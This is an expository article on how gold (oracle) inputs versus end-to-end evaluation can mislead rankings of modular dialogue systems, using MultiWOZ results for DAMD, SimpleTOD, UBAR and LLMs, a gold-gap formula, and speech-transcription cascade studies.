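# Why scores with oracle information can mislead about modular AI systems, and how evaluation design changes the picture

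## Modular systems and the ways of scoring them

A modular AI system divides a task among components that pass results from one to the next. A driverless car's software may have one component that locates nearby vehicles and another that plans a path around them. A program that answers questions from a library of documents may first search for a passage and then write an answer from it. When one component's output is another's input, the first is called upstream and the second downstream.

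To test a downstream component alone, an evaluator has to supply its input. This usually comes from human annotators, who have already marked the right answer for the upstream step. Researchers call it gold or oracle information, meaning correct intermediate information that the evaluator supplies and that the running system would have to produce itself. A gold-input score is the score of a component, or of the rest of a system, when some of its inputs are gold. An end-to-end score is the score of the whole system when it produces all its intermediate information itself. Two systems can rank differently under these two scores. Dialogue systems show this well because researchers have scored the same systems in several ways on the same conversations.

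### One turn of a restaurant booking

A task-oriented dialogue system helps a user get something done, such as finding a hotel or reserving a table. *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes the classic design as a chain of four components: language understanding, a state tracker, a policy and a language generator.

A conversation in *DLGNet-Task* (Olabiyi, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2020) shows what each module has to do. A user wants a table at Caffe Uno, a restaurant in Cambridge. The clerk has asked for the day, time and party size, and the user asks for a table for one on Friday at 10:15.

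Language understanding extracts the three new facts from that sentence. The state tracker adds them to what it kept from earlier turns and writes the belief state, the system's record of what the user wants. Each entry has a domain, a slot and a value, so the record is now (restaurant, name, Caffe Uno), (restaurant, day, Friday), (restaurant, time, 10:15) and (restaurant, people, 1). The tracker has to carry over the restaurant's name because it isn't in the user's latest sentence. With these values the system calls its database or booking service, which returns a reference number, 3UH2KQDP. The policy chooses an action, here to confirm the booking and give the reference. Then the generator writes the reply. Many systems write a placeholder where the number belongs and fill in the number afterwards, so the model doesn't have to learn every phone number and postcode in Cambridge.

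Hosseini-Asl, McCann and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, put the dependencies into equations for their system SimpleTOD, in which one language model produces every step in sequence. Let C be the conversation so far, B the belief state, D the result of searching the database with B, A the action and S the reply. Then

B = f(C), A = f(C, B, D), S = f(C, B, D, A).

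Every later step depends on the belief state. If the tracker had recorded Saturday, the booking would be for Saturday, the action would confirm it, and the user would get a fluent sentence with a reference number for the wrong day.

### Four ways to score that turn

In the most generous design, the evaluator supplies both the gold belief state and the gold action. The system receives the correct record of the booking and the instruction to confirm it, and only has to write the sentence.

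A second design, which the literature calls policy optimisation, supplies the gold state and usually the matching database result, but lets the system choose its action. The system might confirm the booking or ask for something it already has. A tracker that wrongly writes Saturday does no harm in either design, because its output never reaches the policy. The system may not even have a tracker. Nekvinda and Dušek (2021) point out in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* that systems built for the gold-state setting cannot hold a full conversation until someone adds one.

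The third design removes all gold information from within the turn. The system reads the user's sentence, writes its own belief state, searches with it, and picks its own action. The earlier dialogue still comes from a recording. Olabiyi and colleagues call this test end-to-end, but their system received the human clerk's earlier replies as its history. They also copied the booking result from the recording wherever one existed, because they could not rerun the booking. Under that rule, a system that issues a booking call gets the recorded result, 3UH2KQDP, even if it wrote down the wrong day.

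A gold history is a set of correct earlier steps given to a model in place of its own. Yang, Li and Quan (2020) object in *UBAR* that no real system has access to a gold history. They tested their model with the recorded user messages, but kept its own earlier states, actions and replies between them.

The fourth design is live conversation. The evaluator supplies only a goal (a table for one at Caffe Uno, Friday, 10:15), and a person or a simulated user, which is a program that plays the user, pursues it by talking to the system. If the reply repeats the wrong day, a live user can object. In the recording, the user's next message asks for a train on Friday as well, regardless of what the system has just booked.

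| Design | Conversation before the turn | Belief state | Action | User's next message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold state and gold action | Recorded | Gold | Gold | Recorded |
| Gold state only | Recorded | Gold | System's own | Recorded |
| Nothing gold within the turn | Recorded, at least on the user's side | System's own | System's own | Recorded |
| Live conversation | Produced in the test | System's own | System's own | Responds to the system |

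An open-loop test runs a system on recorded situations, so its outputs do not affect what it sees next. A closed-loop test, such as a live conversation, lets the system's outputs change what follows. Driving researchers use the same terms for testing planners on recorded drives and in simulation.

*Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows how odd an open-loop conversation can become. A user asks for Indian food. In the recording, the clerk mentioned five restaurants and asked about the price range, and the user replied that expensive would be great. The system under test instead asks which part of town the user prefers, a sensible question, but gets the same recorded reply that expensive would be great. When a simulated user took over, it replied that the area did not matter and went on to book a table for six.

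Nekvinda and Dušek describe a case where the recording leaks into the belief state too. The recorded clerk had proposed a Chinese restaurant in the centre, while the system under test had only asked about the area. From the next turn on, the system's belief state contained "centre", which neither the recorded user nor the system had mentioned by then.

The term "end-to-end" is also ambiguous because, as Hosseini-Asl and colleagues note, the literature uses it both for a way of training and for a way of evaluating. End-to-end training optimises all the steps together. End-to-end evaluation withholds gold states, actions and replies, and can also be applied to a chain of components that different teams trained separately. Systems don't always combine the two. *DORA* (2021) describes a dialogue system whose last training stage adjusts only the policy and leaves the other modules fixed, yet its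 evaluation is end-to-end. SimpleTOD was trained end-to-end, but its developers also scored it with gold states. Here the term always refers to the evaluation.

### MultiWOZ and its measures

The Caffe Uno conversation comes from MultiWOZ, a dataset of 10,438 written conversations that Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues introduced in *MultiWOZ* (2018). They recruited 1,249 online workers. In each conversation, one worker played a tourist with a list of things to find or book, and another played the clerk of an information centre. The conversations covered seven domains, such as restaurants, hotels and trains. The clerk typed the tourist's wishes into a web form that searched a database. The contents of the form became the belief-state annotation, so the gold states were a by-product of collecting the conversations. According to Nekvinda and Dušek, a later revision of the dataset corrected the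 states in 17.3% of turns. The test set has 1,000 conversations, all of which ended with the tourist's task complete.

Joint goal accuracy, which measures the tracker, is the share of turns in which every value in the predicted belief state matches the gold state exactly. This is strict, since a state with the right restaurant, time and party size but the wrong day counts as wrong. TRADE, one of the trackers that Takanobu and colleagues tested, got 96.92% of individual slots right but 48.62% of whole states.

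A conversation counts towards the Inform metric if, for each domain in the user's goal, the last restaurant, hotel or train that the system offered fits the user's constraints. Success also requires that the system gave every piece of information the user was supposed to ask for, such as a postcode. Most systems write placeholders instead of names, so a scoring script has to work out which restaurant a reply offered. Nekvinda and Dušek explain that whenever a name placeholder appears, the script searches the database with the current belief state, which in a gold-state test is the gold state. The gold state therefore helps both by guiding the reply and by making it likely that the placeholder stands for a suitable restaurant.

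Even the human clerks' own replies score below 100%. When Nekvinda and Dušek ran their script on those replies with the gold states, they got an Inform rate of 93.7% and a Success rate of 90.9%. LAVA, a system that also receives gold states, reached 95.9% and 93.5%, but it would be rash to conclude from these scores that it does the job better than the clerks.

BLEU, a measure borrowed from machine translation, counts short word sequences that a reply shares with the recorded human reply. MultiWOZ papers use it as a stand-in for fluency, on a scale from 0 to 100. Because each reply is compared with only one recorded reply, a good answer in different words scores badly. Cheng and colleagues found that one strong system averaged 19.47, while 4,686 of its 7,372 replies scored below 1. BLEU cannot be used in live conversation, where there is no recorded reply for comparison.

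Many papers fold the last three measures into one number:

Combined = 0.5 × (Inform + Success) + BLEU.

The best baseline in the original MultiWOZ paper had an Inform rate of 71.33, a Success rate of 60.96 and a BLEU score of 18.90. *Structured Fusion Networks for Dialog* (Mehri, Srinivasan and Eskenazi, 2019) lists its Combined score as 85.05, which is 0.5 × (71.33 + 60.96) + 18.90. The weights are a convention. They make a one-point gain in BLEU count as much as a one-point gain in both Inform and Success, and it is hard to see why a user would value those gains equally.

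The gold gap is a system's gold-input score minus its end-to-end score on the same cases and the same measure. In one configuration, DLGNet-Task, the system that Olabiyi and colleagues built, had a Combined score of 86.48 with gold language understanding and gold states, and 80.13 when it had to produce both, a gap of 6.35 points. Because the clerk's recorded replies were available in both tests, the gap includes the points lost by using the system's own understanding and state tracking, but not any points it might lose by using its own earlier replies.

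Gold information can lower a system's score. Yang and colleagues found that their model UBAR had a Combined score of 100.1 when its history was made up entirely of gold states, actions and replies, and 105.1 when it had generated the history itself. They explain the loss with an example of a hotel booking. UBAR had asked a question where the human clerk had named a hotel, and the recorded user then asked to book that hotel. UBAR supplied a hotel's name when its context was its own history. When the context contained the clerk's reply, the name was already there and UBAR left it out of its answer, so the scoring script found no offer from UBAR.

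The absolute numbers should be read with caution. Nekvinda and Dušek report that some gold data had leaked into UBAR's published end-to-end evaluation, and under their own script its Inform rate fell from 95.7% to 83.4%. The hotel example does not depend on those figures, and it shows that a correct gold history can still be the wrong one for the system being tested.

### Why gold inputs became standard

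In the paper that introduced the dataset, Budzianowski and colleagues explained that they wanted a benchmark for choosing actions and writing replies that was "completely independent of the belief tracking". They therefore adapted an earlier system by replacing its trained tracker with the clerks' annotations. They probably had a practical reason too. They described tracking across several domains as still in its infancy, and they reported a tracking result only for restaurants. If every research group had attached its own weak tracker, a difference in scores between two reply generators could have come from the trackers.

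After that, anyone who wanted to compare their results with published ones had to follow the same convention. Mehri and colleagues had built their own language-understanding module, but in their experiments they replaced it with an "oracle" that always returned the gold state, explaining that all previous work had used gold states.

Cost also favored testing on recorded conversations. Such a test needs no users, runs overnight, and gives every system the same inputs. A group that works only on policies can take part without building the rest of a dialogue system. Testing a whole system in conversation requires either people, who are expensive, or a simulated user, which someone has to build and which may not behave like a person. Gold inputs also let researchers trace a fault to one module, which a full-system score does not. If the Caffe Uno booking goes wrong in a live test, the score shows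 only that the conversation failed, and the fault could be in the tracker, the policy or the generator.

Takanobu and colleagues observe that most studies compare a new module only with other modules of the same kind, on the assumption that good modules will make a good system. For rankings, this assumption fails whenever there is a ranking reversal, where system A beats system B under one evaluation design but loses to it under another. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues reported a reversal between SimpleTOD and a rival once the gold states were removed. Gold-input scores are convenient, and a single reversal does not make them useless, but a developer choosing between two components needs to know when a ranking with gold inputs will hold for the full system.

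## A dialogue benchmark where removing gold states reversed a ranking

In the reversal that Hosseini-Asl and colleagues reported, the competing system was DAMD, the Domain Aware Multi-Decoder network, which then had the best published score on MultiWOZ for choosing actions and writing replies. Zhang, Ou and Yu (2019) introduced it in *Task-Oriented Dialog Systems that Consider Multiple Appropriate Responses under the Same Context*.

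DAMD reads the dialogue with one encoder and then uses three decoders in turn to write the belief state, the action and the reply. These are small recurrent networks with 100 units in each hidden layer. DAMD was new in how it learned to choose actions. Human clerks respond differently to the same situation. When nine hotels fit a tourist's wishes, one clerk asks which part of town the tourist prefers and another recommends the Acorn guest house, but a recorded conversation contains only one of these actions. Zhang and colleagues searched the training data for turns in the same situation, pooled the actions that clerks had taken there, and trained DAMD on several of them at each turn. This improves the step from state to action, but presumably does little for a system that has the state wrong.

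SimpleTOD had a different advantage because it started from DistilGPT2, a small language model already trained on a large amount of web text.

The table gives the scores Hosseini-Asl and colleagues published for the two systems on the original version of MultiWOZ. For SimpleTOD, "database results" means the number of entries that match the belief state. In some experiments, it also includes whether a booking succeeded.

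| Gold information supplied | System | Inform | Success | BLEU | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, database results and action | DAMD | 95.4 | 87.2 | 27.3 | 118.5 |
| State, database results and action | SimpleTOD | 93.4 | 83.2 | 17.78 | 106.08 |
| State and database results | DAMD | 89.2 | 77.9 | 18.6 | 102.5 |
| State and database results | SimpleTOD | 84.0 | 72.8 | 16.1 | 94.5 |
| Database results only | DAMD | 76.3 | 60.4 | 16.6 | 85 |
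| Database results only | SimpleTOD | 78.1 | 63.4 | 16.91 | 87.66 |

DAMD leads SimpleTOD by 8 points with gold states but trails it by 2.66 with generated states. The ranking reverses on Inform, Success and BLEU alike. DAMD loses 12.9 points of Inform and 17.5 of Success when it generates its own state, while SimpleTOD loses 5.9 and 9.4 and gains slightly on BLEU. When the evaluator supplies the action as well, DAMD leads by more than 12 points, and most of that lead is BLEU, because its wording is much closer to the human clerk's.

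Hosseini-Asl and colleagues put the gold-state scores in an appendix, as comparisons not essential to their contribution. They concluded that results with partial gold information do not reliably carry over to full systems, and that "only end-to-end evaluation accurately describes the performance of a full system". This conclusion favors their own system, which loses with gold states and wins without them, but that doesn't make it wrong. One genuine reversal is enough to show that a gold-state ranking can mislead, but it cannot show how often this happens or that the end-to-end test they used was accurate.

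### How solid the reversal is

In the tables of Hosseini-Asl and colleagues, DAMD was the only rival with scores for both gold and generated states, and they described it as the only earlier system that anyone had evaluated with generated states. They overlooked SFN+RL, a version of the system that Mehri and colleagues built. Zhang and colleagues list its Combined score as 93.7 with gold states and 83.0 without them, below DAMD and SimpleTOD in both conditions. Among the three systems, only DAMD and SimpleTOD switch places when gold states are removed.

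Hosseini-Asl and colleagues took DAMD's figures from its own paper instead of running the model again, and they miscopied one. Zhang and colleagues report a Combined score of 102.2 for DAMD with gold states, which agrees with the score's formula, while the SimpleTOD paper gives 102.5. That error is harmless, but it is also unclear which database results DAMD received when it generated its own states, and this matters more. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues label that row as using gold database results, saying that prior work did so. Zhang and colleagues describe searching with the gold state for their gold-state experiments, and their results table has no column for the database. If DAMD searched with its own states in the other test, its task was harder than SimpleTOD's in the row beside it.

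Neither set of scores came with error bars, although DAMD's are averages over five training runs. As a rough estimate, the choice of 1,000 test conversations alone gives an Inform rate near 77% a standard error of about 1.3 points. The standard error of the difference between two systems is about 1.9 points, or less if both tend to fail on the same conversations. SimpleTOD's leads of 1.8 points on Inform and 3.0 on Success are therefore about one and one and a half standard errors, respectively. DAMD's 5.2-point lead on Inform with gold states is much less likely to be due to chance. On the matched rows, then, the evidence that DAMD is better with gold states is stronger than the evidence that it is worse without them.

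A version of SimpleTOD that ignored the database is a better example. With gold states, its Combined score was 94.9, about 7 points behind DAMD, and with its own states it was 92.26, about 7 points ahead. On Success, it went from 10.8 points behind to 9.7 ahead, a change far larger than sampling would explain. The comparison is less controlled because DAMD used database results, but that would matter little to a developer choosing between two complete systems.

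The tests with generated states were not fully end-to-end either, because SimpleTOD still read the human clerk's earlier replies, as Yang and colleagues point out. To measure the effect, they trained a model called URUR turn by turn, as SimpleTOD's developers had done. Its Combined score was 94.8 when it read the clerk's earlier replies and 101.8 when it read its own. The exact figures are doubtful because Nekvinda and Dušek later found gold data in the evaluation of UBAR, the paper's main system. Still, the 7-point difference is more than twice SimpleTOD's 2.66-point lead. DAMD reads only the latest reply and SimpleTOD reads all of them, so a change of history would probably affect them unequally and could widen the lead or remove it.

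One likely reason DAMD lost so much more than SimpleTOD without the gold states is that it builds each belief state from its previous one, the last reply and the user's new sentence. A wrong day from the second turn can therefore survive to the end. SimpleTOD rewrites the state from the whole conversation at every turn, and its developers saw it correct earlier mistakes as more turns came in. Pretraining also helped SimpleTOD. When Hosseini-Asl and colleagues started the same network from random weights, it got 16.45% of whole states right instead of 54.54%, and its Combined score on MultiWOZ 2.1, a corrected version of the dataset, fell from 92.98 to 62.89.

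Hosseini-Asl and colleagues also trained three separate language models, one each for the state, the action and the reply, and got nearly the same Combined score as with the single model. The reversal is therefore not good evidence that one unified model beats a chain of modules. It does show that a system can have a clear lead with gold states and still finish behind without them, if upstream errors lower its score more than its rival's by a margin larger than that lead.

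### Gold database results that lowered the score

SimpleTOD's developers tried three arrangements for the database. The model could receive the gold results, a count from a search with its own belief state, or nothing. These are the Combined scores on both versions of the dataset:

| Database results | MultiWOZ 2.0, gold state | MultiWOZ 2.0, own state | MultiWOZ 2.1, gold state | MultiWOZ 2.1, own state |
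|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 94.5 | 87.66 | 95.52 | 87.36 |
| From its own search | – | 91.66 | – | 90.24 |
| None | 94.9 | 92.26 | 94.56 | 92.98 |

When SimpleTOD used dialogue states it had generated itself, it scored lowest with the correct database results and highest with none. UBAR's score also fell when it was given the gold history.

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between the belief states and the database, such as different spellings of a restaurant's name. This can't fully explain the loss, because those spellings also differ when the states are gold, and there the database results made hardly any difference. A mismatch between the count of database matches and the state SimpleTOD generated seems more likely. In training, the count always corresponded to the belief state before it. In the test, SimpleTOD might write that the user wants a cheap hotel in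 the south, then receive the number of cheap hotels in the north, where the user actually wanted one. When the count came from SimpleTOD's own search, so that it matched the generated state again, most of the loss disappeared.

The rows are not a pure test of this idea. A model that ignores the database was also trained without it, so the developers compared separately trained models rather than one model with its input swapped. The choice of model also matters. A larger version of SimpleTOD got 55.76% of whole states right on MultiWOZ 2.1, compared with 54.54% for the smaller one, but had a lower Combined score (90.75 compared with 92.98).

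More strangely, the version without a database had a higher Success rate with its own states (70.1) than with gold states (67.1). The gold state should have helped it find a suitable hotel and answer questions about that hotel correctly. A difference of 3 points on 1,000 conversations may be chance, but the same thing happened on MultiWOZ 2.1, where Success was 70.5 with its own states and 68.6 with gold states. A model that has learned to continue its own text may do worse at continuing text from another source, even when that text is more accurate.

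### How often other pairs changed places

Yang and colleagues collected both kinds of score for five systems. One system, SOLOIST, is a language model trained on other task-oriented dialogues before MultiWOZ.

| System | Combined, gold state | Combined, own state | Gold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFN+RL | 93.7 | 83.0 | 10.7 |
| SimpleTOD, no database | 94.9 | 92.3 | 2.6 |
| DAMD | 102.2 | 85.0 | 17.2 |
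| SOLOIST | 102.5 | 95.7 | 6.8 |
| UBAR | 106.0 | 105.1 | 0.9 |

Among the ten possible pairs of the five systems, only DAMD and SimpleTOD change places, so choosing by gold-state score would pick the better system in the other nine. But gold-state scores are a poor guide to how far apart the systems are. DAMD and SOLOIST are 0.3 points apart with gold states and 10.7 apart without them. For SFN+RL and SimpleTOD, the gap grows from 1.2 points to 9.3. A developer who saw DAMD and SOLOIST as equals, and chose DAMD because it was smaller or cheaper to run, would have ended up with a system that scores 10.7 points lower without gold states, even though the order of the two never changed.

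In *GALAXY*, a later paper by He, Dai and colleagues (2021), four systems rank in the same order with gold and generated states on both MultiWOZ 2.0 and 2.1. The systems are the GALAXY model, a version of it without additional training on dialogues, UBAR and SimpleTOD. GALAXY's Combined score is nearly the same with either kind of state. On MultiWOZ 2.0 it was 110.18 with gold states and 110.35 with generated ones, and on MultiWOZ 2.1 it was 110.79 and 110.76.

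The tracking scores don't support the conclusion that state tracking no longer mattered by 2021. A version of UBAR that Yang and colleagues trained specifically for tracking got 52.59% of whole states right on MultiWOZ 2.0 and 56.20% on 2.1. Nearly half of its states contained an error, or at least disagreed with the annotation, even though its context included the clerk's actual replies, with the names of the restaurants and hotels the clerk had proposed.

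Such errors can leave the Combined score unchanged for several reasons. Inform is based only on the last offer in each domain, so a tracker has time to correct itself. Some errors are in details that don't change which hotels fit. Others are annotators' mistakes, and the system's state is better than the annotated one. Finally, the scoring may never have penalized the system for its errors.

Papers copied all these figures from one another, and no one had recomputed them under the same conditions. For MultiWOZ 2.1, He and colleagues compared two SimpleTOD scores that came from different models: 95.52 with gold states and gold database results, and 92.98 with generated states and no database.

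### Thirteen systems under one scoring script

Nekvinda and Dušek (2021) obtained the outputs of 13 systems, seven end-to-end and six that receive gold states, and scored them all with the same script to remove differences caused by scoring scripts. They could not obtain SimpleTOD's outputs, so its half of the reversal remains unchecked.

The other half changed a great deal. DAMD's Inform rate fell from 76.3 to 57.9 and its Success rate from 60.4 to 47.6. Nekvinda and Dušek attributed this to state-tracking errors that lenient scoring had hidden. Suppose a user wants a hotel in the north, but the system records the south and replies with a placeholder for the hotel's name. A strict script searches with the system's recorded state, finds hotels in the south, and counts the conversation as a failure. A lenient script misses the error because it accepts the placeholder without properly checking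 what it would stand for.

DAMD's Inform rate fell by ten times SimpleTOD's lead on the matched rows, even though DAMD itself had not changed. The new figures make the reversal plausible but not certain. To fall behind DAMD under the strict script, the version of SimpleTOD without a database would have to lose more than 26 points of Inform and 22 of Success, a larger loss than DAMD's. But SimpleTOD's published scores also depend on the script used to compute them, and we can't tell how lenient that script was without SimpleTOD's outputs.

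Besides lenient scoring, gold information in the scoring procedure can also distort results. It can enter through the active domain, meaning the current subject of the conversation. DAMD and UBAR use the same placeholder for a hotel's name and a restaurant's name, so that what they learn about hotels carries over to restaurants. The evaluator then has to decide which of the two a placeholder means. Zhang and colleagues took the domain whose values had most recently changed in the system's belief state, so the choice depends on the system's own output. If the script reads the domain from the human annotations instead, it can hide the system's mistakes. For example, when the user has moved on to restaurants but the system is still offering a hotel, the script treats the placeholder for the hotel's name as a restaurant's name.

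Oracle information can also enter through bookings. When the booking outcome comes from the recorded dialogue, a system that never asked how many people were coming can still receive a successful result, reply with a placeholder for the reference number, and get credit for it. In a working system, the booking would have failed because the party size was missing.

Recorded context also helps a system's score in a way that no script can fully undo. The name of a guest house can enter the belief state from the user's next recorded sentence, just as "centre" did from the recorded clerk's suggestion. The script then searches with that name and gets a suitable result, although the system never found the guest house.

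The 12-point drop in UBAR's Inform rate gives a rough idea of how much gold data can affect scores, though the new script also changed other things. That drop alone lowers the Combined score by about 6 points, so UBAR's gap of 0.9 in the five-system comparison is almost certainly too small. Excluding UBAR leaves six pairs of systems, and the ranking reverses in one of them.

With gold states, LAVA scored two to three points higher than the human clerks, which shows a limit of the measure. The clerks completed every task in the test set, so a perfect script would give them 100 on both Inform and Success. The actual script marked them as failing in about one conversation in eleven, either because the annotations contained errors or because the script didn't recognise the clerk's wording.

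A system can outscore the clerks by avoiding whatever the script penalizes. For example, it could always name a hotel in the same form and add the postcode and phone number, whether or not the user asked for them. LAVA's developers reported a BLEU score of 12.1, by far the lowest of the gold-state results that He and colleagues list, so its wording seems to differ from the clerks'. This is consistent with LAVA having learned to satisfy the script but doesn't prove it, since a good reply in different words also gets a low BLEU score. Near the top of the script's scale, a difference of two or three points between systems may have nothing to do with how well they serve a user. Gold states push systems into this range, where the script's scores are least able to distinguish them.

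### Language models with and without gold states

The systems discussed so far were all trained on MultiWOZ. Hudeček and Dušek (2023), in *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, tested five general-purpose language models without training them on it. They called the model three times per turn, first to name the domain, then to record changes to the belief state, and finally, after a database search, to write the reply. In half of the tests, the prompts for the state and the reply also included two examples from similar conversations, drawn from a store of only ten per domain. The table gives the percentage of MultiWOZ conversations that met the Success criterion.

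| Model | No examples, own state | No examples, gold state | Examples, own state | Examples, gold state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 31 | 47 | 44 | 68 |
| Tk-Instruct, 11 billion parameters | 4 | 18 | 19 | 46 |
| Alpaca-LoRA, 7 billion | 4 | 8 | 6 | 41 |
| GPT-NeoXT, 20 billion | 4 | 6 | 5 | 28 |
| OPT-IML, 30 billion | 3 | 6 | 4 | 28 |

In this table, removing gold states never reverses the order of two models, with or without examples. The same is true if each model with examples and each model without them count as separate systems, ten in all. Some scores tie, but a system that scores higher than another with gold states always scores at least as high without them.

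The gold states again distort the size of the gap between models. With examples, Alpaca-LoRA is 5 points behind Tk-Instruct when both have the correct state, but when they generate their own, Tk-Instruct succeeds about three times as often. Tracking accuracy accounts for much of this difference: Tk-Instruct got 16% of whole states right and Alpaca-LoRA 6%. ChatGPT got 27%, and a supervised tracker reached 60%.

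The measured benefit of the examples depends even more on whether the test supplies gold states. For Alpaca-LoRA, adding two examples to the prompt raised Success from 8% to 41% with gold states, but only from 4% to 6% without them. The examples greatly improved the system's replies, but without gold states it still failed 94% of the time because it kept searching for the wrong things. A developer who looked only at the gold-state result would overestimate how much the examples helped the whole system.

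Based on these results, Hudeček and Dušek suggest combining a language model with a tracker trained for the domain. The gold-state column is a good reason to try this, but we can't use the 68% to predict how ChatGPT would do with such a tracker, because one that gets 60% of states right is still far from perfect. They also tried supplying the correct domain when choosing the examples, but this didn't help, and it made some models do worse. They attribute this to the domain filter removing many useful examples from other domains, such as how to say goodbye or give an address.

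In a small test with real users, who could correct the system, ChatGPT completed 19 of 25 conversations and Tk-Instruct completed 16. Both did much better than in the automatic test, and ChatGPT was again ahead. These models are far weaker than those of 2026, so the absolute numbers are now of historical interest. Hudeček and Dušek could not rule out that some of the models had seen the test conversations in training.

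The order did change on a second dataset, Schema-Guided Dialogue, where Hudeček and Dušek tested the four models other than ChatGPT. Without examples, Tk-Instruct had the highest Success with gold states, at 24%, followed by Alpaca-LoRA at 23% and GPT-NeoXT and OPT-IML at 22% each. When the models used their own states, the order reversed, with GPT-NeoXT and OPT-IML at 17% each, Alpaca-LoRA at 11% and Tk-Instruct at 10%.

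This looks far more dramatic than the case of SimpleTOD and DAMD, but it is weaker evidence. The gold-state scores were within two points of each other, so there was hardly a ranking to reverse. The dataset has no real database, and Hudeček and Dušek put the recorded search results into the prompt in both conditions, so even a model with a useless belief state had the right answers in its prompt. The two winners got about 1% of whole states right, which is hard to reconcile with a 17% Success rate, since Success requires the system to capture every slot correctly.

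## When unequal sensitivity to upstream errors reverses a ranking

DAMD finished behind SimpleTOD because removing the gold states lowered its score by more than its lead. The same arithmetic applies to any two systems, and it is simplest when they share an upstream component, as when two reply generators get their belief states from one tracker.

Suppose the tracker writes a wrong state on a share e of the test cases. On all the others it writes exactly the gold state, so a system gets the same input in both tests and has the same success rate, s. On the cases with errors, let g be the system's success rate when the evaluator supplies the gold state, and w its success rate with the tracker's wrong one. Then

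gold-input score = (1 − e) × s + e × g

end-to-end score = (1 − e) × s + e × w

gold gap = e × (g − w).

A downstream component's score drops sharply from gold inputs to real upstream outputs only when upstream errors are frequent and greatly harm its performance. If component A leads component B with gold inputs, the ranking reverses exactly when A's drop exceeds B's by more than that lead.

### A worked example

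Let the tracker be wrong on 40% of cases. The table gives invented success rates, in percent, for two systems that share it.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| The 60% of cases where the tracker is right | 95 | 88 |
| The other 40%, with gold input | 80 | 78 |
| The other 40%, with the tracker's wrong input | 15 | 40 |
| Gold-input score | 89 | 84 |
| End-to-end score | 63 | 68.8 |

A scores higher than B on correct inputs, and the gold-input test contains no others, so it doesn't show B's advantage on wrong inputs. When the input is wrong, A loses 65 points and B loses 38. This happens in 40% of cases, so A's overall score falls by 0.4 × 65 = 26 points and B's by 0.4 × 38 = 15.2. A's drop is 10.8 points larger, which outweighs its 5-point lead on gold inputs and leaves B 5.8 points ahead.

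A would win with a better tracker. If the success rates stay fixed while the tracker's error rate e changes, A's end-to-end lead is 7 × (1 − e) − 25 × e, or 7 − 32e points. The lead reaches zero at e = 7/32, so B leads once the tracker is wrong on more than about 22% of cases.

This calculation assumes that the input is identical on the cases that count as correct. If the tracker spells a hotel's name differently from the annotators and the spelling affects the reply, that case belongs in e. Both scores must also use the same measure, averaged over the same cases. A language model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs, so each rate should be an average over repeated runs. Otherwise, some of the gap may be due to chance.

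The reversal condition only rearranges four scores, so it needs fewer assumptions and no experiment could refute it. Experiments can show whether the gaps in real systems differ enough to matter, and why.

### What the DAMD and SimpleTOD gaps leave open

DAMD's gold gap was 17.5 points and SimpleTOD's was 6.8, a difference of 10.7 that exceeds DAMD's 8-point lead. Each system had its own tracker, so e differed between them as well as g − w. DAMD's states may have been worse, or wrong states may have hurt its later steps more. The designs give some reason to suspect that wrong states hurt DAMD more. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, DAMD chooses an action from the user's latest sentence, the belief state and the database result, so a request from three turns ago can affect that choice only through the state. SimpleTOD rereads the whole conversation before it acts. But SimpleTOD could also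 have gotten the same scores by having a better tracker, and neither paper gives DAMD's joint goal accuracy. Running each system's later steps on the other's states would separate the two explanations.

*What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) gives an example in which the upstream component alone reverses the ranking. Two modules write literature reviews from the papers that a search finds. If the search finds a fraction c of the papers needed, module A scores 0.8c and module B scores 0.5c, so A is the better writer for any given set of papers. With every paper supplied, A would score 0.80 and B 0.50. But A's search finds 20% of the papers and B's finds 40%, so the full systems score 0.16 and 0.20, and the ranking reverses. Replacing A's writer with B's would lower the score of A's system from 0.16 to 0.10.

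Han and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they compared seven published systems for writing biomedical reviews. The top-ranked system was the only one given the bibliography of the review it was supposed to match.

They also prove a more general version of the gap formula, for inputs that can be wrong to varying degrees. It bounds the distortion from unequal inputs by how far each system's input is from a common one, multiplied by the most that system's score can change per unit of change in its input. For the two writers, these multipliers are 0.8 and 0.5.

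### Tests with a shared upstream component

Speech recognition suits this kind of experiment because researchers can add noise to a recording and give the same faulty transcript to several models. In *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025) generated speech from written dialogues and added echo and office sounds at increasing volume. They transcribed the speech with the recogniser Whisper and gave the transcripts to four language models. At the worst noise level, about 90% of the words were wrong.

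The ranking changed as transcription errors increased. In meeting summarization, GPT-4o-mini ranked first with clean transcripts and last with very noisy ones. In question answering, it beat Llama-3.1-8B at low noise but lost to it at high noise. All the models read the same transcripts, so better transcription for some models can't explain the change.

The result for summaries is weaker than the one for question answering. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, there were only 35 transcripts, and the models' scores over the whole range of noise did not differ significantly. The question-answering test had 2,083 questions and compared the answers with reference answers. The models' summaries got significantly worse only once roughly 20% of the words in the transcripts were wrong, so a reversal at heavy noise may not matter for clear recordings.

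Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, ran a similar test and found that four language models kept the same ranking at all eight levels of noise. They used Whisper to transcribe 1,500 spoken questions at each level, then gave the models each transcribed question with a clean copy of the passage that contained the answer. At the heaviest noise, where about half the characters were wrong, the models kept 63% to 71% of their gold-input F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer.

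When every system loses the same fraction of its score, the ranking can't change. If that fraction is a third, the leader loses more points than its rival, but the difference is only a third of its lead. The strongest model, EXAONE, lost 28.4 points and the weakest, SOLAR, lost 19.4, but EXAONE had started 20.7 points ahead. Jung and Choi attribute the similar proportional losses to information destroyed in transcription. In their setup, the question reached the models only through the transcript, so a stronger model had little else to work from.

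### Why an average error rate is not enough

In the worked example, A succeeds on 95% of the cases where the tracker is right and 15% of those where it is wrong. The gap between A's score with the correct state and its score with the tracker's output is 26 points. Multiplying the 80-point difference by the tracker's 40% error rate gives 32 points, which is too high because the tracker's errors fell on harder cases, and A would have failed a fifth of those even with the correct state.

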